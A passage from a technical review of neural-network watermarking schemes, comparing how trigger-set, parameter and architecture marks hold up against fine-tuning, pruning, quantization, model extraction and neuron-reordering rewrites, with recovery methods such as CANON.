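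They also deleted all the added layers from GPT-2 and trained what was left for another 100,000 steps.

| Layers deleted | Right key passes | Wrong key passes | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.863 | 22.2% |
| 3 | 0.916 | 0.002 | 17.7% |
| 5 | 0.954 | 0.002 | 7.3% |

In the one-layer version, deletion makes the watermark useless, because a wrong key then passes almost as often as the right one. The attacker loses little model performance, since LAMBADA accuracy stays close to the original 22.5% and WikiText perplexity barely changes, although the BoolQ score falls to almost zero. Masrani and colleagues' claim that deletion severely damages the model therefore fits the three- and five-layer versions much better than the one-layer version.

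Surprisingly, some of the mark survives even when all the added layers are removed, so part of it must be in the original parts of the model that were trained at the same time. Adding more layers can make the mark harder to remove, but GPT-2 with five added layers had lost most of its BoolQ score before any attack.

### VertMark: two words that should mean the same thing

*VertMark* presents another way to avoid fixed answers, for language models that specialise in medicine, finance or law. The owner picks a rare word and makes the model treat it as a common word from the field. In a legal model, "Lodging" might stand in for "contract". The owner does this without any training, by overwriting the rare word's row $E[t]$ in the embedding table with a scaled and slightly noisy copy of the common word's row $E[r]$:

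$$E_{\text{marked}}[t] = \frac{1}{1.5}\,E[r] + \text{noise}$$

The default is eight such pairs. A private key and a hash determine the rare words, which ties them to the owner. The owner chooses the common words by hand. The whole process takes about 11 seconds, and task scores changed by less than one point.

To check a suspect, the owner sends a text containing the common word, then the same text with the rare word in its place. A marked model should give the same answer both times, whether it is naming drugs or predicting share prices. Since some models would ignore the swap anyway, the owner also tries a control word that isn't part of the mark. For classifiers and similar models, the score is

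$$\text{watermark accuracy} = \frac{b - a}{b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of texts for which the rare word changes the answer, and $b$ is the number for which the rare word and the control word give different answers. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 20, the score is 90%. The score is 100% when $a$ is 0 and $b$ is 1, so the percentage is hard to interpret without the counts. For generated text, the owner measures how similar the two replies are in meaning and counts the pairs whose similarity is above a threshold.

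Across 13 tasks, the scores ranged from 80.5% to 94.1%. Up to 21.8% of individual test texts falsely indicated the mark on an unmarked model, so the owner needs to test many texts and set a threshold well above that rate.

The same experiments tested passthrough layers, which scored between 96.1% and 100% on six text-generation tasks, higher than VertMark on every one. On seven language-understanding tasks, their scores ranged from 25.3% to 100% and averaged 68%, far below the 96% to 97% that Masrani and colleagues reported for BERT. The gap suggests that the original figures don't hold for every classifier, although the models and tasks were different and researchers who test a rival's method may not find its best settings.

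The common words VertMark uses have to matter to the new task, so a mark built from legal terms may be hard to read in a model retrained on cooking texts. In the legal tests, replacing the common legal words with rare ones cut the score on a classification task from 87.0% to 47.7%.

### MeMark and a replaced output layer

Riaño and colleagues designed MeMark for cases where users keep a model's inner layers but replace the whole output layer. It works on spiking neural networks, whose neurons send each other short pulses instead of continuous values. As pulses arrive, a neuron builds up an internal value called its membrane potential, and it sends its own pulse when this value reaches a threshold.

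The key consists of a secret input, a list of neurons and moments, and one bit for each. When the owner runs the secret input, a neuron whose potential has reached its threshold gives a 1, and a neuron below it gives a 0. To embed a bit, training raises or lowers the potential until it is on the correct side of the threshold. The loss uses the distance to the threshold, because a pulse shows only whether the potential reached it. When Riaño and colleagues trained on the pulses directly, about half the bits came out wrong.

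Researchers watermarked SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million weights, 20 times, using a different 64-bit key each time. A match requires at least 51 of the 64 bits to be correct, which random guessing would achieve about once in a million tries. The 20 marked models each had between 55 and 62 correct bits. These counts did not change when the output layer was replaced and retrained with the rest of the network frozen.

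The same networks also carried a second mark in their outputs, so the two marks can be compared directly. After the replacement, 50.7% of the second mark's bits were wrong, no better than guessing. Riaño and colleagues also retrained the inner layers of a smaller network for a new task. Some bits changed at first, but all were correct again after 200 steps.

MeMark requires white-box access, and the verifier has to find the right neurons. When Riaño and colleagues reordered the neurons without changing what the network does, the average reading fell to 32.6 of 64 bits. It recovered after they matched the neurons to those in the original release.

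### From task dependence to layer dependence

MeMark reads the same bits whatever the output layer does, but it works only in spiking networks, which few commercial models use. Other inner-layer marks are also tied to particular architectures: Tang and colleagues' frequency components exist only in convolutional filters, and PPMoE needs a mixture-of-experts model. Uchida and colleagues expect their method to work in other kinds of layer, but they tested it on convolutional ones. To mark an attention layer, an owner has to find a quantity that, like the filter average, doesn't change with reordering, and then test the method again.

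| Scheme | What a new user has to keep | Kind of network |
|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | The marked layer, at the same width | Convolutional in the tests |
| Riaño and colleagues | The marked neurons | Spiking |
| *VertMark* | The embedding table | Language models |
| Gu and colleagues | The trigger word's row in the embedding table | Language models |
| Masrani and colleagues | The added layers, or enough of the mark in the original ones | Transformers |

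The owner therefore has to predict which parts of the network later users will keep, which is usually easier than predicting their tasks. Someone who fine-tunes a language model nearly always replaces the output layer if the task needs new classes, but has good reason to keep the rest because it holds the results of expensive training. In the VertMark experiments, resetting a medical model's embedding table to random values removed the mark, but also lowered the model's score on a test of relations between chemicals and proteins from 85.5 to 66.4. The embedding table is at greater risk when someone adapts a model to another language and gives it a new vocabulary, since they may then replace many of its rows for reasons unrelated to the mark.

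## Does the watermark survive fine-tuning, pruning and other changes to the weights?

Many watermarks survive ordinary changes to a model's weights but not a determined attempt to remove them. Most people who change a downloaded model's weights are fine-tuning it on their own data, pruning it to save computation, or quantizing it to fit a smaller machine. Someone who wants to hide where the model came from can use the same methods more aggressively.

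### What each change does to a mark

Fine-tuning weakens a trigger-set watermark because the new data contains no triggers. Training no longer reinforces the chosen answers, so the model can lose them as its weights change to fit the new examples. Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, treat this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier task while learning a new one. A parameter watermark loses a bit only when the changes flip the sign of the weighted sum of parameters that encodes it.

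Pruning either sets small weights to zero or deletes whole neurons. It threatens a trigger set most when a few neurons carry the mark. Huang and colleagues deleted 5% of the neurons in their patch-marked classifier, choosing those that seemed most important to the mark. The patch's success rate on test images fell from 90.39% to 85.04%, still far above chance, while ordinary accuracy fell from 79.47% to 78.85%. Their conclusion that sparser marks resist pruning better contradicts their mathematical model, which predicts that a mark concentrated in few neurons is easier to prune.

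Quantization rounds every weight to one of a limited set of values. If the values are a step $s$ apart, the typical rounding error is $s/\sqrt{12}$. In Uchida and colleagues' layer, each of the 576 numbers is an average over 64 filters, so much of the error cancels. With key entries of typical size 1, each weighted sum changes by about

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{576}{12 \times 64}} \approx 0.87\,s$$

If the weights lie between −0.4 and 0.4 and the new format allows 16 values, as 4-bit storage does, the step is about 0.05, and the sum changes by about the same amount. That is too small to flip the watermark bit if training has pushed the sum to 3, where the smooth value is 0.95.

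A scheme with smaller margins can lose some bits. *LineageMark* (2026) also reads its bits from the signs of weighted sums, in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. All four of its messages survived 8-bit quantization intact, and more than 90% of each message was still readable after 4-bit quantization.

Overwriting means embedding a second mark with the same scheme and a new key. *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a potent attack on parameter watermarks and also lists pruning as effective. But when Lukas and colleagues tried overwriting and pruning on Uchida and colleagues' scheme, neither removed the mark. Long random keys interfere little with each other, so one layer can hold several messages. In *LineageMark*, four users marked the same model in turn, and the earlier marks stayed readable, though none of the users was trying to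 erase the others' marks.

| Change | Trigger set | Parameter watermark | Architecture watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Can fade, because the new data contains no triggers | Loses a bit when a weighted sum changes sign | No effect |
| Setting small weights to zero | Usually a small effect | Usually a small effect | No effect |
| Deleting channels or layers | Depends on which neurons carry the mark | The key may no longer fit the layer | Can change the message |
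| Quantization | Usually a small effect | Small unless the rounding is coarse | No effect |
| Overwriting | Adds new triggers, and the extra training may weaken the old ones | Adds a message, and the old one often survives | Requires a new layout |

The large comparisons of removal attacks leave out architecture watermarks, so the evidence below concerns trigger sets and parameter watermarks.

### Ordinary use is a milder test

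Ordinary users have no reason to train a model more than their task requires, and many users of language models leave most of the original weights unchanged. *LineageMark* kept all four messages through five parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods. Three of these (prefix-tuning, P-tuning and prompt-tuning) train extra inputs and leave the original weights unchanged, so a watermark in those weights was very likely to survive. Full fine-tuning is a harder test, and Brown and colleagues' forensic mark lost fewer than 3% of its raw bits in a short run of ordinary instruction training.

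Image researchers also use "fine-tuning" for different treatments. In *ComMark* (2025), a trigger-set scheme, it means 100 passes of training that change only the last layer. In tests of *DeepTracer*, training that changed only the last layer did less damage to both the watermark and the model's ordinary accuracy than training that changed every layer.

Someone trying to remove a watermark can fine-tune more aggressively, give up some accuracy, combine several removal methods, or choose a method suited to a particular watermarking scheme. But without the key they cannot check whether the watermark is gone, so they may stop too early or damage the model more than necessary.

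### Eleven schemes against the same attacks

Until 2021, most designers tested their own watermark against a few attacks they chose. Lukas and colleagues ran the first broad comparison across both families, testing seven trigger-set schemes, three that use weights or activations, and DAWN, which leaves the model's weights unmarked. The source models were image classifiers with 94.20% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.48% on ImageNet.

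Lukas and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it pushed the watermark accuracy below the scheme's decision threshold and lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by at most five percentage points. They tried several settings for each scheme and each attack, then assumed that the defender and the attacker would each choose their best settings. This prevents a scheme from failing merely because of a bad configuration.

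Their thresholds, which allowed a 5% false-match rate, favoured the owner. For Uchida and colleagues' scheme, matching 58% of the bits was enough to count the watermark as present. An owner would want much stronger evidence in a real dispute, so a watermark that failed even this test had been removed.

No scheme survived every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each model lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by about three points for EWE and at most two for the other schemes. No single attack removed all the watermarks on both datasets. The table shows where three of the attacks succeeded.

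| Scheme | Fine-tuning with a strong penalty on the weights | New network trained on the model's outputs | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped pattern | CIFAR-10 | Both | Both |
| Noise | Neither | Both | CIFAR-10 |
| Unrelated images | Neither | Both | Both |
| Adi and colleagues | Both | Both | Both |
| EWE | CIFAR-10 | Neither | Both |
| Frontier stitching | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | Both |
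| Blackmarks | CIFAR-10 | Both | CIFAR-10 |
| DeepMarks | Neither | Both | Both |
| *DeepSigns* | Neither | Both | Both |
| Uchida and colleagues | Neither | Both | Both |
| DAWN | ImageNet | ImageNet | ImageNet |

(Blackmarks hides bits in the classes that a model gives to adversarial examples. DeepMarks stores its message in weights, much as Uchida and colleagues do.)

Parameter watermarks seem to withstand general damage to the weights but are weak against an attacker who knows how the owner reads them. Uchida and colleagues' mark survived every kind of weight modification except weight shifting, which Lukas and colleagues designed for marks read from a layer's filters. Weight shifting removed all three parameter watermarks on both datasets. Reordering neurons, which leaves a model's behaviour unchanged, also removed *DeepSigns*. Parameter watermarks took the least time to remove on ImageNet.

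Model extraction did the most damage overall. In the version called transfer learning, the copier starts with a network trained on other images and continues training it on the source model's answers. Lukas and colleagues say that this removed every mark on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results show that DAWN survived. On ImageNet, the noise triggers and Blackmarks survived. Combining transfer learning with label smoothing, which makes the training answers less certain, removed all eleven marks on both datasets. The parameter watermarks were unlikely to survive extraction because their keys fit particular weights and the copy has different weights.

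Computing was affordable, but suitable data was harder to get. Training the ImageNet model from scratch took 100 hours on one graphics processor and cost about $43 at the time, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. A successful copy needed about 5,000 unlabelled images for CIFAR-10 and at least 500,000 for ImageNet. When the copier had only images from a different source, almost all the CIFAR-10 watermarks survived, and no ImageNet copy was accurate.

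### Fifty-five models with trigger sets

*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2021) compared eleven trigger-set schemes, each embedded in classifiers for five image datasets, for a total of 55 marked models. The attacker had half of the test images, as well as unrelated pictures that the stolen model had labelled.

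After ten passes of fine-tuning, 19 models matched fewer than 10% of their triggers and lost no more than five points of accuracy. If verification required 80% of the triggers to match, 36 models failed. Plain pruning had much less effect, leaving seven models below 80%. However, Lee and colleagues seem to have pruned only fully connected layers, which contain few of the weights in most of these networks.

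Their attacker did even better when it knew the owner's scheme but not the specific triggers, because it could make imitation triggers and train the model to ignore them. The table shows the share of triggers still matched on CIFAR-10.

| Triggers | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning by someone who knows the scheme | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped pattern | 24.5% | 26.9% | 100% |
| Noise | 99.1% | 3.8% | 100% |
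| Unrelated images | 99.1% | 17.3% | 100% |
| Adi and colleagues | 60.0% | 54.0% | 100% |

Trigger sets of unrelated images with a single shared label survived ordinary fine-tuning best, with at least 92% of trigger labels still matching on all five datasets. They lost most of that advantage when the attacker knew the scheme. Knowing the scheme did not help the attacker against triggers made with stamped patterns, because the attacker's imitations of them were poor.

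The 80% threshold is too strict for random labels. An unrelated ten-class model would match 60 of Adi and colleagues' 100 triggers with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³⁴, so their mark is still strong evidence after this fine-tuning. The 10% threshold is too low, since an unrelated model reaches it about half the time. Counting how many of the 55 models lost their marks requires a threshold suited to each trigger type.

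Lee and colleagues also trained new networks on the stolen models' answers. Sixteen of these networks fell below the 10% threshold and 26 below the 80% threshold while staying accurate enough to count. An attacker can instead look for triggers among incoming requests, without changing the weights. For 38 of the 55 models, a detector distinguished triggers from ordinary images at least 85% of the time.

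### A guarantee within a fixed distance

These results suggest that each new watermark lasts until somebody finds a better attack. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this with a mathematical guarantee that their watermark survives any sufficiently small change to the weights.

"Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing" measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. If one weight moves by 0.3, another by 0.4 and the rest stay the same, the distance is 0.5. The method repeatedly adds random noise to the weights during training and trains the noisy versions to give the chosen answers to the trigger inputs, so the watermark does not depend on one exact set of weights.

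Verification uses noise too. The verifier makes many noisy copies of the suspect model, tests each on the trigger set and takes the median watermark accuracy. This requires the weights, so the guarantee covers only a white-box check. If $\theta$ stands for the source model's weights and $\delta$ for the thief's changes, it states that

$$h_{50\%}(\theta + \delta) \;\ge\; h_{\Phi(-\epsilon/\sigma)}(\theta) \qquad \text{whenever } \|\delta\|_2 < \epsilon$$

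Here $h_p$ is the watermark accuracy at percentile $p$ among the noisy copies, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a distance of 1 and noise of strength 1, $\Phi(-1)$ is about 0.16, so no change to the weights smaller than 1 can push the median accuracy below the original model's accuracy at the 16th percentile. The median cannot change much under a small shift because the new distribution of noisy copies overlaps heavily with the old one.

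For a CIFAR-10 classifier with stamped text as its trigger, the guaranteed watermark accuracy was 100% up to a distance of 0.6, 93% at 0.8, 51% at 1 and 5% at 1.2. A distance of 1 is small, since spreading it evenly over the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18 changes each weight by about 0.0003.

Fine-tuning moves the weights much further. Bansal and colleagues measured a distance of 2.85 after one pass through the data at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 19.93 at 0.001. The model leaves the region where the watermark is guaranteed to survive after about a third of a pass at the lower rate and a twentieth of a pass at the higher one.

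They reply that a guarantee against changes larger than 1.8 would be meaningless, because the most harmful change of that size cuts the model's accuracy to 8.4%. But a thief would not choose the most harmful change. Fine-tuning shows that a copy can differ from the original by much more than 1.8 and still be useful, and an owner most needs to recognise such copies.

The mark can still survive outside the guaranteed region. The table shows the watermark accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 50 passes.

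| Treatment | Ordinary trigger set | Certified mark, black-box check | Certified mark, white-box check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.0001 | 17.2% | 9.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning, rate 0.001 | 14.1% | 10.9% | 100% |
| Training on the source model's chosen labels | 29.7% | 81.3% | 100% |
| The same, with a strong penalty on the weights and a rate of 0.1 | 8.0% | 27.0% | 0% |

The noisy check greatly helps an owner who has the weights, at least on this dataset. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning at the higher rate reduced all three scores to zero. An owner without the weights gains nothing against fine-tuning, because the black-box scores are close to chance. The certified watermark also lowered ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy from 89.3% to 86.0%.

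The perfect white-box scores might not depend on the watermark. All the triggers in this test share one label, and a network disturbed by strong noise might put almost every picture into a single class. A verifier should run the same check on unmarked models before treating a high score as evidence of a watermark.

### Fading and recovery in a 2025 comparison

Newer designs have not solved the problem of fine-tuning. Ngo and colleagues tested five ways of embedding a trigger set in CIFAR-10 models, including Adi and colleagues' method, EWE and the certified watermark. The other two were ROWBACK, which spreads the mark across a network's layers, and APP, which trains the mark to withstand disturbances to the weights. They tested all five on a ResNet-18 and three on a small vision transformer (an image model built like a language model).

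Ngo and colleagues trained each model on 200 triggers, then fine-tuned it for 50 passes on images held back from the original training. Every scheme lost watermark accuracy, with ROWBACK usually losing the most, and none was consistently best across trigger types and learning rates.

Triggers that all shared one label generally lasted longer than triggers with several labels, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' results for unrelated images. But shared labels are weaker evidence of ownership, so the owner must choose between a longer-lasting watermark and stronger evidence.

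A watermark that fine-tuning seems to have removed can sometimes return. Ngo and colleagues retrained the fine-tuned models for 30 passes on the owner's original training images, without any triggers. In models that had been gently fine-tuned, watermark accuracy rose again for noisy, unrelated and adversarial triggers, in some cases to 100%. For stamped-text triggers, accuracy recovered poorly and sometimes fell further.

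They explain this with the shape of the training loss, which they picture as a landscape of valleys. The original training leaves the model in a valley where it gets both the photographs and the triggers right. Gentle fine-tuning moves the model up the side, and the old photographs pull it back down. Stronger fine-tuning may carry it into another valley.

An owner could use this in a dispute, but only with access to the weights or if the host lets customers fine-tune the suspect model. Ngo and colleagues say that only a previously marked model regains a high score after retraining, but a judge would still want to see unmarked models go through the same process.

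Owners who let customers fine-tune a model could have them mix in some of the original data. This slowed the loss of noisy and unrelated triggers on ResNet-18 and helped EWE most, but it did not help with the vision transformer.

The same study included copies trained on the marked models' answers. On ResNet-18, EWE kept 65% to 69% of its triggers for three of the four trigger types, while Adi and colleagues' method kept at most 19.5% for any type. But EWE's ordinary accuracy was only about 82%, compared with 87.86% for an unmarked model. On the vision transformer, APP kept 96.5% of its unrelated triggers. Retraining on the original data did not restore marks the copies had lost.

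### Making the trigger harder to imitate

Fine-tuning attacks rely on the model forgetting its triggers. Unlearning attacks are more direct. They reconstruct something close to the trigger and train the model to stop responding to it. The unlearning attack in the main results of Lukas and colleagues' 2021 comparison removed none of the eleven watermarks, but later versions are much stronger.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues argue that these attacks work because a marked model responds to many inputs besides the real trigger. If a patch of random pixels produces the chosen label, so do thousands of similar patches, and an attacker needs to find only one. Their scheme, *SEW*, adds noisy versions of the patch to the training data with correct labels, so the model learns to respond to the exact patch and very little else.

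To measure the difference, they add increasing noise to the trigger until the model is undecided between the chosen label and another one. For a CIFAR-10 classifier called VGG16, the noise needed fell from 0.3569 without the extra training to 0.0364 with it. The patch contains 108 numbers (6 × 6 pixels in three colours), so the volume of possible substitutes shrinks by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{0.3569}{0.0364}\right)^{108} \approx 10^{107}$$

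Qiu and colleagues compared SEW with ten other trigger-set schemes. This table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results after three unlearning attacks, Dehydra, MOTH and FeatureRE. Each score is the share of triggers still matched, averaged over three runs.

| Scheme | Noise the trigger tolerates | Dehydra | MOTH | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped pattern | 0.3505 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Unrelated images | 0.2702 | 4.7% | 53.7% | 7.3% |
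| EWE | 0.3862 | 4.7% | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Adi and colleagues | 0.0663 | 14.7% | 76.3% | 97.0% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.1138 | 88.7% | 62.7% | 97.7% |
| ISSBA | 0.0371 | 4.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| SEW without the extra training | 0.3569 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| SEW | 0.0364 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

The comparison between the last two rows is convincing because they use the same trigger and differ only in the extra training. SEW's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 92.79% before the attacks and between 90.72% and 92.18% after them. The extra training added about one second to a 73-second pass.

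However, a precise trigger does not by itself prevent removal. Dehydra removed ISSBA, which gives every image its own faint trigger and tolerates almost as little noise as SEW. Exponential weighting, which changes how the model's weights enter the calculation during embedding, resisted Dehydra well even though it tolerates three times as much noise as SEW.

SEW also withstood ordinary fine-tuning and pruning of the last convolutional layer, and its watermark accuracy fell only at settings that badly damaged the model. Its precision does make it vulnerable when a host alters incoming pictures. With moderate noise on every input, SEW's watermark accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 92.97% to 62.56%. Few hosts would accept that loss of ordinary accuracy for all their customers, but a host who could recognise suspicious pictures might add noise only to those.

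Qiu and colleagues left out model extraction, arguing that someone with enough data and computing power would rather train their own model. Lukas and colleagues made copies of an ImageNet classifier for $10 each, which makes that argument doubtful for image models of this size.

### Why the percentages do not line up

Each scheme did well in its own tests, but the tests differ too much to rank the schemes by the percentage of the watermark that survives fine-tuning. *DeepTracer*'s CIFAR-10 mark disappeared only when pruning removed 90% of the weights, which had already ruined the model. The hashed parameter watermark in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* survived every fine-tuning test, even when training on all the weights continued for 100 passes. *LineageMark* kept its four messages after random pruning of 40% of the weights.

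| Comparison | Models | Attacker's data | When the mark counts as lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukas and colleagues | Two large image classifiers | A third of the training images for changing weights, all of them for extraction | Below a level that 5% of unmarked models reach |
| Lee and colleagues | Small and medium image classifiers | Half the test images, plus unrelated pictures | Below a bar set between 10% and 80% |
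| Bansal and colleagues | ResNet-18 | As much as the owner has | No fixed threshold |
| Ngo and colleagues | ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer | 30% of the available training images | No fixed threshold |
| *SEW* | Three image classifiers | The default for each attack | No fixed threshold |

More data lets an attacker train harder without losing accuracy. An attacker with a third of the training images can repair damage that would leave the model useless to one with only a few hundred images. The choice of threshold can also reverse the verdict on whether a watermark survived. Sixty matches out of 100 would pass MPAI's 40% rule but fail Lee and colleagues' strictest one.

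Model size may matter even more. The models in these five comparisons are small image classifiers by current standards, and Lukas and colleagues found marks harder to remove from ImageNet models than from CIFAR-10 models. It may not follow that marks in large language models are safer still, because users fine-tune those models in other ways and a thief can start from many public models. The evidence for language models comes mostly from designers testing their own schemes, as when Masrani and colleagues tried pruning and deleting their own passthrough layers. A comparison like that of Lukas and colleagues would be much better evidence if it tested both families in the same language model against attackers who know each scheme.

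## Can a rewrite that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged hide a parameter watermark?

A thief can change a network's parameters without changing any of its outputs. This can make the usual check fail for many parameter watermarks, but an owner who kept a copy of the source model can often undo the change.

### Two neurons, three sets of weights

An example network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron adds up its weighted inputs, replaces a negative total with zero and multiplies the result by its outgoing weight. The first neuron has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 5, and the second has incoming weights 1 and 3 and outgoing weight 2. For the input (1, 1), the neurons produce 1 and 4 before the outgoing weights are applied, so the output is 5 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 13.

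Swapping the two neurons along with their outgoing weights only changes the order of that addition. Rescaling also leaves the output unchanged. If someone multiplies the first neuron's incoming weights by 5, it produces 5 instead of 1, and dividing its outgoing weight by 5 cancels the difference. This holds for every input because multiplying a total by a positive number never changes its sign.

Suppose the owner has embedded the message 1, 0 in the four incoming weights, using the key rows (1, −1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The sign of each row's weighted sum of the four weights gives one bit, as in Uchida and colleagues' scheme.

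| Version | First neuron (in; out) | Second neuron (in; out) | Output for (1, 1) | Weighted sums | Bits read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −1; 5 | 1, 3; 2 | 13 | 5, −3 | 1, 0 |
| Neurons swapped | 1, 3; 2 | 2, −1; 5 | 13 | −5, 3 | 0, 1 |
| First neuron rescaled | 10, −5; 1 | 1, 3; 2 | 13 | 17, 1 | 1, 1 |

The verifier multiplies each key entry by the weight in the same position, so after the swap it multiplies the entries meant for one neuron by the other neuron's weights. If the key is long and random, the verifier reads about half the bits wrong after a thorough reordering, as it would from an unrelated model. A trigger-set check is unaffected, so if (1, 1) is a trigger and 13 is its chosen answer, all three versions pass.

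Uchida and colleagues average a layer's filters, which protects the mark if someone reorders them. Averaging doesn't protect it if someone reorders the previous layer's filters, because this also reorders the marked layer's 64 input channels and moves the 576 averaged numbers in blocks of nine. The owner can't try every order, since 64 filters have about 10⁸⁹ of them.

### Nine schemes that failed

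Reordering neurons had already removed *DeepSigns* in Lukas and colleagues' comparison. *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation* (Yan, Pan and colleagues, USENIX Security 2023) presents a more general attack. Besides reordering and rescaling neurons, the attack adds new ones whose combined effect on the output is zero and disguises them among the real ones. It needs no training, no data and no knowledge of the watermark.

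A rewrite of this kind was tested on nine white-box schemes. Five read their marks from weights, two read them from activations, and two use passports. All nine published checks failed after the rewrite, and the models performed exactly as well as before. For instance, the classifier carrying Uchida and colleagues' mark scored 91.55% both before and after.

Most of the checks could not run because the marked layer now had more channels than the key was built for. Yan and colleagues added a simple repair, which drops the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer is the right size. Even with this repair, one version of the attack left 47.59% of the bits in *DeepSigns* wrong. The lottery-ticket scheme, which stores a signature in the pattern of weights that remain after pruning, held up much better once the repair had corrected the layer's size. Its weakness therefore came partly from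 how its designers had written the check.

Extra neurons could also change a message stored in channel counts. In the earlier example of Zhao and colleagues' architecture watermark, a layer cut from 64 channels to 36 encodes the bits 10. Adding six neurons brings the layer to 42 channels, a pruning rate of 0.34, which the verifier reads as 01.

Yan and colleagues found that a verifier who knew how the attack worked could find and remove all the added neurons, but still couldn't read the marks without knowing how the thief had rescaled the other neurons. They concluded that the verifier needs the original marked model to compare with the stolen one and restore the neurons' order and scale.

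### How CANON restores the layout

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) answered this attack in *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* Their method, CANON, relies on a constraint that the attacker can't avoid. In a modern network, one layer often feeds several later layers, and the outputs can only stay the same if the effects of the added neurons cancel in every one of them. This leaves a pattern that a verifier can search for:

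1. CANON runs the suspect model on a set of probe inputs, which can be synthetic or public, and records how strongly each channel responds to each probe.
2. It groups channels that are active on the same probes and checks whether their responses are proportional.
3. For each group, it adds up the channels' effects on every later layer. If the total is close to zero in all of them, it deletes the group. Otherwise it merges the group into one channel.
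4. It rewrites all the later layers to fit the channels that remain, and keeps the channel order consistent wherever two branches of the network join.
5. The verifier runs the original watermark check on the result.

Suppose one channel responds to three probes with 2, 0 and 4, and another with 1, 0 and 2. The second response is always half the first. If the next layer gives these channels weights of 3 and 4, one channel with a weight of 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 can replace them both. If the weights are 3 and −6, the total is 3 − 0.5 × 6 = 0, so CANON can delete both channels, provided that their effects also cancel everywhere else. In general, the merged weight is

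$$w_{\text{merged}} = \sum_j \alpha_j\, w_j$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the size of channel $j$'s response relative to the channel that CANON keeps.

The fourth step uses the same idea for a whole layer. If $y$ is the old list of activations and $y'$ the shorter one, a matrix $M$ connects them:

$$y = M y' \qquad \text{so} \qquad W y = (W M)\, y'$$

CANON replaces the weights $W$ of each later layer with $WM$, which leaves that layer's output unchanged. If it corrected each layer separately, a correction in one branch could leave the channels in another branch misaligned.

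Jiang and colleagues tested the same nine schemes in four convolutional networks: ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet. The first two join branches by adding their channels, while the other two place the channels side by side. The attacks increased the number of channels by 20% or 50% in each round. Two of the five attack variants combined several kinds of added neuron. Most of the tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and others used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

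They report 100% recovery in every test, with no change in accuracy. CANON usually took about ten seconds, and most runs finished in under a minute. It didn't change the structure of watermarked models that hadn't been attacked, so a verifier can run it routinely without first determining whether an attack has occurred.

### The 100% figure and the owner's copy

CANON removes extra channels without using the original model, but the 100% figure depends on an untouched copy of the marked model. Jiang and colleagues, who say that CANON works without the original, match each recovered channel to one in that copy, allowing for a different order and scale.

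They also ran the checks directly on the recovered weights, without the matching. The table shows the share of bits read correctly for four of the schemes on ResNet-18 with 20% extra channels. RIGA reads its message with a small trained network instead of a fixed matrix, and DeepIPR is a passport scheme. Ranges cover the five variants of the attack.

| Scheme | After the attack | After CANON, matched to the owner's copy | After CANON, read directly | Read directly, if the attacker had not deliberately reordered or rescaled |
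|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida and colleagues | 45.3% to 60.9% | 100% | 43.0% to 60.2% | 57.8% to 100% |
| *DeepSigns* | 48.4% to 55.5% | 100% | 45.3% to 50.0% | 59.5% to 100% |
| DeepIPR | 40.6% | 100% | 35.9% to 60.9% | 57.8% to 100% |
| RIGA | 45.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% to 99.2% | 96.9% |

Without the owner's copy, only RIGA's watermark was readable, and results for the other eight schemes stayed close to guessing. The last column shows that this is because reordering and rescaling cause most of the damage that remains after CANON removes the extra channels.

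CANON shows that recovery works automatically in branched networks and against mixed attacks, but the verifier still needs the original marked model, as Yan and colleagues concluded. This is a modest requirement for most owners, who have every reason to keep their own model. It matters more if the owner wants outsiders to check the claim without seeing that model.

If every channel in the marked layers matches the owner's copy exactly, one model almost certainly came from the other, regardless of the watermark message. The watermark is still useful for linking the model to a dated key or to the customer who received that copy.

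*Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (2021) counters reordering with specially made inputs whose responses reveal the order of the neurons. The verifier runs these inputs, puts the neurons back in place and then uses the original check. The inputs have to be prepared for each marked model, whereas CANON can use general probe inputs.

Jiang and colleagues tested only rewrites. Someone who uses a stolen model may also fine-tune it, and training could make duplicated channels drift apart until their responses are no longer proportional. It is an open question how much drift CANON can tolerate.

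### Rewrites inside a transformer

CANON is more seriously limited for language models because it does not carry its channel changes through attention or layer normalization, which rescales a token's activations using their overall average and spread. Both steps mix information from many channels, and almost every transformer block contains attention and some form of normalization. The results on four convolutional networks therefore don't show whether a similar repair would work for transformers.

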